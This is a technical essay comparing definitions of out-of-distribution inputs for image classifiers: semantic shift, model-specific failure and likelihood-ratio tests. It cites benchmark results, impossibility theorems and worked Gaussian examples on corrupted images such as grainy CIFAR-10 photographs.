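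The loss of accuracy on clean images is less certain. Li and colleagues also report a significant loss there, but Zhang and colleagues used the same outlier set and type of network and saw accuracy fall only from 95.06% to 94.63%. Their CIFAR-10 benchmark has no corrupted images, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the larger loss on those.

This experiment supports the semantic view less than it may seem to. The classifier was trained to be uncertain about photographs of new classes, which stood in for outliers, but not about grain. This training, a popular way of detecting new content, made the classifier less robust to corruption. Supporters of the semantic view want both robustness and detection of new content, so they have more reason to worry about this result than people who are happy to reject grainy images.

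The invariance argument is sound, but it applies only to the classifier's own scores. A separate generative model can react to grain without making the classifier less robust. The system could then both label the cat and warn an engineer about the camera. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) call for detecting both new content and changed conditions. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to recognize other cars by day. It needs one detector for new objects, such as bicycles, and another for nightfall, when the objects are familiar but recognition will probably get worse.

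### When corruption destroys the content

The hardest case for the semantic view is a cat under so much noise that the label no longer holds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given a noisy image y is

$$p(c \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_k p(y \mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

As the noise grows, p(y | c) becomes nearly the same for every class, so p(c | y) approaches p(c). For CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, the probability of each class approaches one tenth, so even a perfect classifier could do little better than guess.

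The definition by P(Y) does not account for this, because the labels come from the clean originals and so have the same distribution at every severity. OpenOOD v1.5 accordingly counts all its corrupted images as in-distribution, including the fifth that have severity 5, whether or not anyone could still name the object. Neither of Zhang and colleagues' reasons applies to an image that has lost its object, since a person would no longer say "dog" and a system that rejected the image would lose only a guess.

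It is unclear how many benchmark images are this bad. The standard ImageNet classifier in OpenOOD v1.5 correctly labels 76.2% of the clean photographs but only 54.4% of the whole in-distribution set. Given the numbers of images, this implies an accuracy of roughly 35% on the corrupted, restyled and newly collected images combined. People can recognize most cartoons, so much of the failure is probably due to the classifier rather than lost content. Still, this classifier is far from meeting the standard that "a good system should recognize it".

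The obvious fix is to count an image as in-distribution only if its content is still recognizable. The survey's looser definition already allows this, since no model can generalize to an image that has lost the information it needs. Most supporters would probably accept the change. The drawback is that the test would then depend on whether a person or classifier can still read the label from the image, which varies among people and among classifiers, rather than on whether P(Y) has changed.

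Pure noise shows why the survey's rule needs some repair. Ahmed and Courville mention noise only as a test that is too easy, and neither OpenOOD v1.5 nor the three original full-spectrum benchmarks include it. By the survey's rule, noise should be an outlier because it has no label to share with the training data. But suppose one picture of static comes from a random number generator and another from adding noise to a photo of a cat until nothing of the cat is left. Under the rule, the first picture is an outlier and the second is in-distribution. A detector receives only the pixels, which could be identical, so it could not tell the two pictures apart.

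### Content without labels

For a classifier, the labels determine what counts as content. Wang and colleagues give each image a set of attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes determine the label, while covariate attributes can vary freely without changing it. Relabelling the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs as "sharp" or "grainy" would make grain a semantic attribute and the presence of a cat a covariate one.

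These generative models are trained without labels. Ahmed and Courville object to the habit of presenting such models as if they needed no task, because nobody cares about every way an image can vary. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) goes further, arguing that semantic anomalies cannot be distinguished statistically from normal data, since images vary in many ways and only some of these count as anomalous. Li and colleagues likewise call the definition of an outlier "user-defined" when they discuss generative models.

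A supporter can answer that the labels come from the person who runs the detector, who knows that cats and horses matter and grain does not, even if the model has no access to that distinction. This is a fair defence of the definition as a standard for judging detectors, but it gives no reason to expect the likelihood to meet that standard, because the model is trained to predict every pixel value and grain alters nearly all of them.

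If a model treated whatever varies among its training images as incidental, it would not learn to ignore heavy grain. CIFAR-10's cats differ in colour, pose and background, but hardly any of the photographs are very grainy. Freedom from grain would therefore be one of the dataset's most constant features, and a grainy cat would depart from the training images more clearly than a cat of an unusual colour.

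The full-spectrum paper by Yang and colleagues tries to separate content from style with a score called SEM. It assumes that an image's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a non-semantic part x_n that are independent of each other, so that

$$\log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}.$$

The score models p(x) with features from the last layers of a neural network, and p(x_n) with the mean and spread of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect style. Both are density models, so this is a likelihood score of a sort. But the network is a classifier that learned its features from labels, and Yang and colleagues say that separating semantic from non-semantic features is still an open problem.

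## The case for asking whether the system still works

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should flag an input if the deployed classifier would get it wrong, whatever kind of shift caused the error, and accept it otherwise. Grainy photographs of cats would then be judged one by one, because flagging them all would discard images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and accepting them all would let its mistakes through.

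### The model-specific definition

Suppose a classifier f has learned a set of known classes, and an image x has the true label y, which may or may not be one of them. Averly and Chao give the image a second label,

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y,\\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y,\end{cases}$$

and a detector should flag x exactly when z = −1. They call the definition model-specific because z depends on f as well as on the image.

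| Image | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a known class | Accept | Flag |
| Corrupted or restyled image of a known class | Accept | Flag |
| Image of a new class | Cannot happen | Flag |

A CIFAR-10 classifier can only output classes it was trained on, so it misclassifies every image from a new class, and the house number is an outlier for any such classifier. The grainy cat is an outlier only if the classifier misclassifies it. The same is true of a clean cat, even one from the training set.

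Averly and Chao present the two rival rules as special cases. Flagging every covariate-shifted image would be right if the classifier made no mistakes on clean images and got every shifted one wrong, while accepting them all would be right if it never mislabelled a known class. Real classifiers fall between these two extremes.

Nobody knows y while the system is running, so the detector has to predict z from a score. The simplest score is the classifier's softmax confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass. Averly and Chao require this only of the clean images that are correctly classified. Misclassified images tend to score lower, so leaving them out allows a stricter threshold. With that threshold, all five detection methods they tried on a standard ResNet-50 caught more images of new classes.

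### Two networks on the same pictures

In their main experiment, Averly and Chao compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP-ResNet50, a similar network trained on a much more varied set of captioned images. The test images all show known ImageNet classes. In the table, "accepted" is the share of images that pass a softmax detector whose threshold lets through 95% of clean images.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | ResNet-50 accepted | CLIP accepted |
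|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4% | 59.5% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% | 71.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.0% | 22.8% | 81.5% | 89.5% |

ResNet-50 classifies 36.2% of the renditions correctly and CLIP 60.6%, so rejecting every rendition would discard these correct predictions needlessly. Accepting every rendition would let through errors on the remaining 63.8% and 39.4%. Because of this difference in accuracy, at least 24.4% of the renditions are outliers for ResNet-50 but not for CLIP. Among the newly collected photographs, at least 12.9% are outliers for CLIP but not for ResNet-50.

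None of these test sets contains noise or blur, so the experiment makes the general argument without testing it on grain.

Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better a detector can separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Part of this relationship follows arithmetically from their measure, F1, which combines the share of accepted images that the classifier gets right with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. A detector that accepted every rendition, and so separated nothing, would score 0.53 with ResNet-50 and 0.75 with CLIP.

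### One cat at five severities

Two classifiers label the same photograph of a cat with noise added at severities 1 to 5. Classifier A had ordinary training, and classifier B also trained on noisy images. The answers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Severity | A's answer | Outlier for A? | B's answer | Outlier for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | No | Cat | No |
| 2 | Cat | No | Cat | No |
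| 3 | Dog | Yes | Cat | No |
| 4 | Dog | Yes | Cat | No |
| 5 | Frog | Yes | Dog | Yes |

The images at severities 3 and 4 are outliers for A but not for B. If an engineer replaces A with B, they stop being outliers even though their pixels haven't changed.

A generative model gives each image the same likelihood whichever classifier is in use, and its training doesn't tie that likelihood to the classifier's failures. Blur, for instance, can lower accuracy while raising the likelihood. If the likelihood fell steadily as noise grew, a threshold between severities 2 and 3 would suit classifier A, and one between 4 and 5 would suit classifier B. Even then, A may fail on another cat at severity 2 and still recognize a truck at severity 4.

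In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The network still recognized one of the cats at the highest brightness, but it misclassified a frog in an original photograph. Guérin and colleagues ask whether images brightened by a factor of 2, most of which the network still labels correctly, should count as out-of-distribution, and they see no objective threshold for deciding.

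A single right answer can also be luck. At severity 5 there may be nothing left of the cat, yet a classifier that answered "cat" to all static would get z = +1. One repair is to flag an image when the probability of an error,

$$1 - p(f(x) \mid x),$$

exceeds a chosen limit, where p(f(x) | x) is the chance that the classifier's answer is the true class. Once noise has destroyed the content, any answer on CIFAR-10 has a 90% chance of being wrong. The rule then flags the ruined images that the semantic view lets through, and it still accepts mild grain.

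### Errors that a perfect outlier detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues define a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition to avoid the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution". Even a clean, in-distribution image can be out-of-model-scope. The ResNet-34 mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

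To measure how much they differ, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that was perfect by the usual standard, meaning it rejected every image a benchmark counts as an outlier and accepted all the others. They used two networks and 27 outlier sets. Nine sets contained new classes, nine had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and nine had adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool a network.

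In most experiments with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary test images. In the corruption and attack experiments, the detector missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The 7% depends on the mix of images. If a test has n familiar images with error rate e, and m images of new classes, the perfect detector catches a share

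$$\frac{m}{m + en}$$

of all errors. With equal numbers and a 5% error rate, that is 95%. With one new-class image for every hundred familiar ones it is 17%, since five errors on familiar images get through for each one it catches. Most working systems probably see far more familiar images than new ones, so the experiment may well understate the problem.

### Real lights and camera settings

Most corruption tests alter a finished image file. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, altered the lighting and camera settings instead. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs, some of which have lost essential visual features.

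Three standard detection scores clearly separated ordinary images from pictures of textures, which served as new content. The scores for the ImageNet-ES photographs spread across the whole range between those two groups. Baek and colleagues conclude that labelling all of these photographs as in-distribution, or all as outliers, leads to large detection errors, and recommend the model-specific definition.

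Accuracy is better evidence than the spread of scores, which a supporter of the semantic view could blame on the detectors, since the photographs still show familiar objects. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of the photographs correctly in its best camera settings and 4.5% in its worst. Anyone who wants to catch errors would be wrong about most of the photographs in one of these groups if they called both groups in-distribution or both out-of-distribution.

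ImageNet-ES also has real counterparts to classifiers A and B. ResNet-50 correctly classified 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure, while DINOv2-g, a network with 1.1 billion parameters, correctly classified 84.3%. At least 52.1% of these photographs are therefore outliers for ResNet-50 but not for DINOv2-g. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a glowing screen differs slightly from photographing an object, so the exact figures may not apply to a camera outdoors.

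### Which scores find the errors

The plain softmax score is hard to beat for catching a classifier's mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it with a range of specialized scores on new classes, on images from new sources and on all 15 main corruptions of CIFAR images at five severities. They measured the error rate among images whose score passed a threshold, then averaged that rate over all possible thresholds. With softmax and a small convolutional network, the average was 0.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 9.3% on corrupted ones. Switching to a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet lowered the average on corrupted images to 1.0%, a far larger reduction than any change of score achieved.

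The Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax on the corrupted images with the same transformer, at 1.6%, but better on new classes from Tiny ImageNet. No score from the literature beat softmax across the full range of failures.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) found the same pattern on larger images, averaging over 13 networks. The detectors had to separate corrupted ImageNet images that the network classified correctly from those it misclassified and from images of new classes. Softmax reached an AUROC of 80.8%, while ViM, a newer score that also uses the network's internal features, reached 70.7% and the Mahalanobis score reached 57.1%. ViM also had trouble with ImageNet-ES, accepting many photographs taken at settings where the classifier was almost always wrong.

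Such averages may not hold for a different mix of corruptions. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests failure detection on 45,000 corrupted ImageNet images, made from 1,000 photographs with 15 corruptions at three severities. It points out that a score that outperforms another on every corruption separately may not do so on every mixture. When the images are pooled, the AUROC also compares images across corruptions, such as a misclassified foggy image with a correctly classified blurred one.

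All of these scores come from classifiers. They show what a generative detector would have to beat, but not how well one would do.

### When errors come in degrees

A right-or-wrong label doesn't suit every task. A system that outlines tumours in a scan can be partly right. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, therefore measure how much quality the system loses on the shifted scans that a detector lets through:

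$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(S_0 - S(x,y))\cdot \mathbb{1}[x \text{ accepted}]\big].$$

EPD stands for expected performance drop. S is the quality of one outline, usually its overlap with a correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1, and S₀ is the average quality on ordinary scans. A rejected scan adds nothing to the loss, but the detector must accept 95% of ordinary scans, so it can't eliminate the loss by rejecting every scan.

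How good a detector looks depends heavily on the measure. A simple detector based on brightness histograms picked out brain scans with artificial motion artefacts at an AUROC of 99%, but even without a detector those artefacts reduced overlap by only 0.01, so detecting them could help very little. On chest scans with elastic distortion, the same detector cut the loss of overlap from 0.35 to 0.01. For the mildest corruptions, detectors had an AUROC of only 50% to 60%, but the outlines were hardly any worse, and Vasiliuk and colleagues say a detector can safely ignore such scans.

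They also trained the system on altered scans, including noisy ones. Averaged over all the shifted CT scans, which included heads and livers as well as chests, the original system made about 1.5 more false detections per scan than it did on ordinary scans. The retrained system, without a detector, made about 7 fewer than the original did on ordinary scans. Adding any of the seven detectors worsened the figure, partly because the measure gives no credit for a scan that the system refuses to process.

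### Objections from monitoring and testing

An engineer watching for a failing sensor wants to know about the grain at severity 1. Under the failure definition, a detector should not flag it until severity 3 with classifier A or severity 5 with classifier B, so a more robust classifier delays the warning. For this reason, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) uses a detector that looks for departures from normal operating conditions, and explicitly rules out predicting individual errors as a goal.

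A failure flag also doesn't show why the system failed. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that finding new classes still matters for systems that keep learning, because they need to collect examples of those classes. A blurred photo of a cat that the classifier has mislabelled would also be flagged as a failure, but it isn't an example of a new class.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose separate monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their example is a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the operating conditions, another looks for departures from the training data, and a third looks for signs that the network is about to fail. Defining an outlier as an input on which the system fails therefore covers only the third monitor. Using separate monitors seems the most sensible answer,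 although it gives up the idea that a single definition of an outlier can serve everyone.

The correct flags also change with every classifier, so a benchmark can't publish a fixed list of outliers. Jaeger and colleagues describe how this can distort comparisons when a detector requires changes to the classifier's training. If the changes make the classifier worse, they may add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises the detector's AUROC even as the whole system gets worse. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the error rate among accepted images, which counts the extra mistakes against the system. For any one classifier, the flags are easy to work out if the test images have labels, and a corrupted copy keeps the label of its original.

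Images seen in deployment have no labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops a test for shifts that worsen a model's performance, and the test needs fewer samples when performance drops more. A test on a batch of images can warn an engineer that a camera has begun to cause errors, but it can't identify which images the classifier got wrong. Vasiliuk and colleagues use another way to work without labels, which is to count false detections. If a system built to find lung nodules reports one in a head scan, that detection must be wrong.

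### A generative model with no task to fail

A generative model used alone has no correct answers to be tested against. Jaeger and colleagues want tests based on failures wherever a classifier's mistakes matter, but they accept that anomaly detection may have no underlying task and no labels.

A generative detector often guards another system, and it can then be judged by that system's task. In Jaeger and colleagues' scheme, any function of the image can serve as the score, including the log-likelihood. The detector is right to flag a grainy image of a cat if the classifier would have labeled it "dog".

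When there is no other system to test, one could test the generative model on a task of its own. Compression is the obvious choice, and the model would fail when an image needs too many bits. This test is equivalent to a likelihood threshold, because a likelihood in bits is also the length of the code the model would need to store the image. It would easily pass the house numbers, since Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs fewer bits for them than for CIFAR-10's own test photographs.

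Reconstruction looks more promising, but whether it marks the grainy cat as an outlier depends on what the designer counts as a good reconstruction. Dario and colleagues mention detectors that compress an image with an autoencoder, rebuild it and measure the error, though they list these as a way to spot departures from the training data. If the rebuilt image is supposed to match the input, a model that copies every speck of grain succeeds and one that returns a clean cat fails. The first model fails and the second succeeds if the target is the clean original, but nobody has the original when the system is running.

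Another possible standard is to flag an image when people can no longer tell what it shows. This standard doesn't depend on the classifier or require a trained network, and it makes sense for a model whose pictures are meant for people. But it is a poor guide to whether a machine will fail. Baek and colleagues found that some photographs taken at the camera settings where ResNet-50 performed best were so pale that people would struggle to recognize what they showed, while some taken at its worst settings were easier for people to recognize. Guérin and colleagues raise the same objection to benchmarks in which people decide what counts as an outlier. The human standard is more or less the semantic view with a limit on how damaged an image can be before its label stops counting.

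## The case that outliers cannot be defined without naming alternatives

The definitions so far compare an image with a single reference, which is the training distribution, the known classes or the deployed classifier. On the fourth view, a detector must also compare it with other sources the image might have come from. An example from discussion of the forum post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* is a long run of sixes. A fair die is exactly as likely to produce twenty sixes in a row as any other particular sequence of twenty rolls, but people still suspect a loaded die because it would produce the run far more often. Someone who suspected that a person had made up the rolls would look for a different sign, such as too few repeated numbers.

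### One training set and two faults

Suppose the training data are single numbers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution p perfectly. Noise with variance 3 turns the data into N(0, 4). Contrast loss that halves every value turns them into N(0, 0.25). For each fault, one can compare the density q of the corrupted data with p:

$$\text{noise: } \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \tfrac12\, e^{3x^2/8}, \qquad \text{contrast loss: } \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = 2\, e^{-3x^2/2}.$$

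The ratio for noise grows as x moves away from 0, so the best test for noise flags values far from 0. The ratio for contrast loss is largest at 0, so the best test for contrast loss flags values close to 0. Log p(x) is a constant minus x²/2, so likelihood falls with distance from 0. The test for noise is therefore the usual rule of flagging low likelihood, but the test for contrast loss has to flag high likelihood.

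| Test, set to flag 5% of clean values | Noisy values caught | Low-contrast values caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag values more than 1.96 from 0 | 33% | Less than 0.01% |
| Flag values less than 0.063 from 0 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Flag both extremes, 2.5% of clean values at each | 27% | 5% |

The AUROC of the likelihood is 70.5% for noise and 29.5% for contrast loss, and reversing the score swaps the two figures. A detector that flags both extremes flags low-contrast values no more often than clean ones.

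Zhang and Wischik (2022) use nearly the same example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, where the alternative has a very small variance. They conclude that a correct model can be expected to give some outliers higher likelihood than its own training data, and that this has nothing to do with neural networks.

### Comparing two densities

Once q is named, the best test follows from a theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that flags x when q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold catches the most inputs from q, so it also has the highest possible AUROC. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this holds whether q consists of a new class, a corruption or a different domain.

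Li and colleagues use the ratio to criticize generative detectors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. In general, p(x) alone reveals nothing about this ratio, however accurately a model has learned it.

The right threshold for the ratio depends on how common the fault is. In the example with noise, the ratio at x = 3 is 14.6, but if only one input in a hundred is noisy, the probability that an input there is noisy is 13%.

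A plain likelihood threshold is a special case of the ratio test in which q is constant, as Zhang and Wischik point out, following Bishop. For images whose brightness values have a fixed range, a constant density describes independent pixels with every level equally likely, which is pure noise. The likelihood is therefore the ideal score for detecting such noise, and it has reached an AUROC of 100% on that task. The theorem does not guarantee that it will detect blur, contrast loss or images of house numbers well.

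Much of the dispute about the grainy cat can be restated as a choice of p and q. Viviers and colleagues put grainy cats in q. The rule of Yang and colleagues puts them in p with the clean photographs and only new classes in q. For Averly and Chao, q consists of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson theorem gives the best score for each choice of p and q, but it gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

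Zhang and Wischik go further and define the semantics of p as whatever features are absent from q. If q contained grainy copies of the training photographs, for example, the semantics of a cat photograph would be its lack of grain. This definition seems to me the weakest part of their proposal, or at least the furthest from ordinary usage.

### When a worse model detects better

Li and colleagues show that the density model that best fits the training data can be very different from the one that best detects outliers. In their example, the training data follow N(0, 1), the outliers follow N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1), where only μ can vary. The model fits the training data best at μ = 0, where its likelihood detects outliers with an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving μ to the left improves detection because the likelihood then falls steadily from left to right across the data, as the ideal ratio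 test requires. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 92.1%, even though the model's fit to the training data becomes arbitrarily bad. If the outliers followed N(−2, 1) instead, the AUROC would approach 7.9%.

The same thing happens with larger models. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features for ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit in steps by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one. Detection of new classes improved at every step. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted new samples worse, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true density.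 Yet it detected photographs of celebrities better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96% for the true density, because its errors happened to lower the likelihood of the faces more than that of the samples.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no score works against every alternative. Suppose a detector computes a score from a single input, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution P. If the score does not, in general, determine the input, then there is some distribution other than P against which the detector does no better than guessing.

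The proof constructs Q by splitting a draw from P into two stages. One can draw a score t as P would, then draw an input from among those that have this score. To build Q, leave the draw of the score alone and change only the draw of the input. For each t in some range, choose a group A of the inputs with that score, and make the group rarer by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$q(x \mid t) = \frac{1}{C_t}\, p(x \mid t) \times \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if } x \in A,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

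where C_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q differs from P because inputs in A are now less common. The scores, however, have exactly the same distribution as before, so any threshold flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P, and the AUROC is 50%.

In the paper's example, P is a round bell curve on a plane, so a point's likelihood depends only on its distance from the centre. Moving every point onto one diagonal line without changing that distance leaves the distribution of likelihoods unchanged, even though the difference would be obvious in a plot.

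Combined corruptions can have a similar effect. Suppose the pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, and a detector scores an image by the average of its squared values. Halving the contrast cuts that average to 0.25, and adding noise with variance 0.75 brings it back to 1. Washed-out, grainy images then score the same on average as clean ones.

Statisticians have related results for tests that use many samples. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) calls it well known that any test of fit has little power against small departures, except in a finite number of directions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the theorem to pairs of alternatives that one score cannot tell apart.

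The theorem rules out any claim to detect outliers in general, with no limit on the alternatives. It proves that for each score there is some Q that the score cannot detect, but not that there is a single Q that no score can detect. Q also need not resemble a real fault. It could be CIFAR-10 with slightly fewer cats facing left, a change that nobody needs to detect from one photograph. The construction uses only inputs that P could produce, so it leaves open whether a detector can catch everything outside P's support.

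### Likelihood depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to likelihood scores for a different reason. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how images are encoded. Re-encoding an image with an invertible function divides its density by the factor the function stretches volume by around that image. The same adjustment appears in a normalizing flow's likelihood.

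Measuring brightness in different units can change how the densities of two images compare. Image files usually store something close to the square root of the light that reached the sensor. If v is a stored value between 0 and 1, then L = v² approximates the light. Switching from v to L multiplies the density by 1/(2v) for each value, which raises the density of dark images relative to bright ones. A dark photograph gains 1 bit per value over one whose stored values are all twice as high, or 3,072 bits for an image the size of those in CIFAR-10. That is nearly as large as the 3,300-bit advantage that house numbers had under Glow.

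Le Lan and Dinh propose as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding the inputs should not change which of them are outliers. They then prove that density scores violate this principle. For almost any ranking of the inputs, a re-encoding that alters only one coordinate can make the density follow that ranking. With two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can also swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Training a model to map images to a standard bell curve therefore does not fix the problem.

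Re-encoding the data does not change the ratio q(x)/p(x), because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. A plain likelihood threshold is equivalent to a threshold on this ratio with q held constant, but a density that is constant in one set of coordinates is generally not constant in another. For example, static whose stored values are evenly spread is not evenly spread in units of light. Applying a plain likelihood threshold in new coordinates therefore tests against a different alternative.

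Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely scramble inputs to mislead a detector, but cameras and image software apply transformations that nobody chose with detection in mind. The argument also applies less directly to models that assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values, since relabelling the brightness levels does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the choice of levels is arbitrary.

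Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that an image outside the support of p has zero density in every coordinate system, so no re-encoding can rank it above a training image. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the data leaves no image outside the support, the same problem that camera noise raised for defining outliers by support.

### The trouble with typical sets

Since both very low and very high likelihoods can point to a fault, one might flag both. A typicality test does this by flagging x when

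$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| > \varepsilon,$$

where H is the average of −log p(x) for the training distribution. Flagging both extremes did poorly on single numbers but works very well on an image-sized input. For 3,072 independent values from N(0, 1), the sum of squares is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The noise in the earlier example raises it to about 12,288, and the contrast loss lowers it to about 768. A threshold on each side catches both faults almost every time.

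Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath nevertheless consider the typical set an arbitrary definition of what belongs. If each digit in a long string of ones and zeros has a 75% chance of being a one, the most probable string is all ones, but it is not typical, because typical strings contain about 75% ones. Replacing one typical string in the set with the all-ones string keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, but turns an ordinary string into an outlier. The reasons for using the typical set were its small size and high probability, and these are equally good reasons for using the altered set.

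Li and colleagues make a similar argument about which feature should be typical. Among points with 3,072 independent N(0, 1) coordinates, the point with every coordinate equal to 1 is at the usual distance from the origin, about 55, but the mean of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations above the expected value of 0. The origin has the expected mean, but its distance of 0 is far below the usual 55.

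These criticisms count against typicality as a definition of outliers, but much less against using it to detect noise or contrast loss. It detects these faults well in the example because someone has already specified them.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also reject typicality as an explanation of the house-number result, because it would require that the true CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers, which they find implausible. They blame errors in the models instead, and these errors could be tiny. Suppose a million training images are equally probable and 10,000 outliers are impossible. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the outliers gives each of them a higher probability than any training image, but its average log-likelihood on real data drops by only 0.01. They also trained a PixelCNN++ to give high likelihood to pictures of clothing and low likelihood to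 handwritten digits. The AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

Zhang and Wischik think a correct model could produce the house-number result without any model error, but nobody has the true density of CIFAR-10 to check this. Model error is a less natural explanation for the result on washed-out photographs, since a real camera can produce one on a hazy day. The PixelCNN++ experiment fits either account, because the researchers specified the alternative during training.

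### Faults that nobody has listed

Engineers install detectors partly to catch surprises, and they cannot list every future fault in advance. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write that demonstrating safety requires methods for handling novel and uncertain situations throughout a system's life. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that the unfamiliar inputs in driving are different each time. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier recognized bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

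*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) agrees that detection is ill-posed when the alternative can be anything. It therefore flags whatever lies outside the support of the training distribution, which requires no alternative. Camera noise is a problem for this definition, and the paper's justification also fits it poorly. The paper argues that an input is effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly. This is close to Averly and Chao's criterion, but a classifier can fail on images well inside the support.

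Learning theorists have looked for conditions weaker than a complete list of alternatives. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems but find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic and work out when detection is learnable, both when a single guarantee must cover all cases and when it need not.

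A broad family of plausible corruptions is a practical compromise, and a short calculation suggests that a long list costs little. Suppose the list has K faults with densities q₁ to q_K, and the detector uses their average as its alternative. If fault j has occurred, then

$$\log_2 \frac{\frac1K\sum_k q_k(x)}{p(x)} \;\ge\; \log_2 \frac{q_j(x)}{p(x)} - \log_2 K.$$

Not knowing which fault occurred therefore lowers the log-ratio by at most log₂ K bits. For the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at five severities, K is 95 and the loss is at most 6.6 bits. In the example with 3,072 independent values, the average log-ratio for noisy inputs is about 3,600 bits, so the loss hardly matters. It could matter for a faint fault whose log-ratio is only a few bits.

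The densities are harder to obtain, since each q is as difficult to model as p. In practice, detectors often use a collection of stand-in outliers. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does so because the true alternative is unknown. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) widens such a collection by transforming it during training, to limit the worst-case error. This limit is useful only if the widened collection covers the outliers that later appear.

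A broad family of alternative distributions is probably enough for a camera maker concerned with sensor noise, poor focus and compression, because the physics of the device limits what can go wrong. It is not enough for a skin clinic if the family omits images with purple ink. Adding more distributions does not solve this, because the impossibility theorem applies to a family that includes every distribution.

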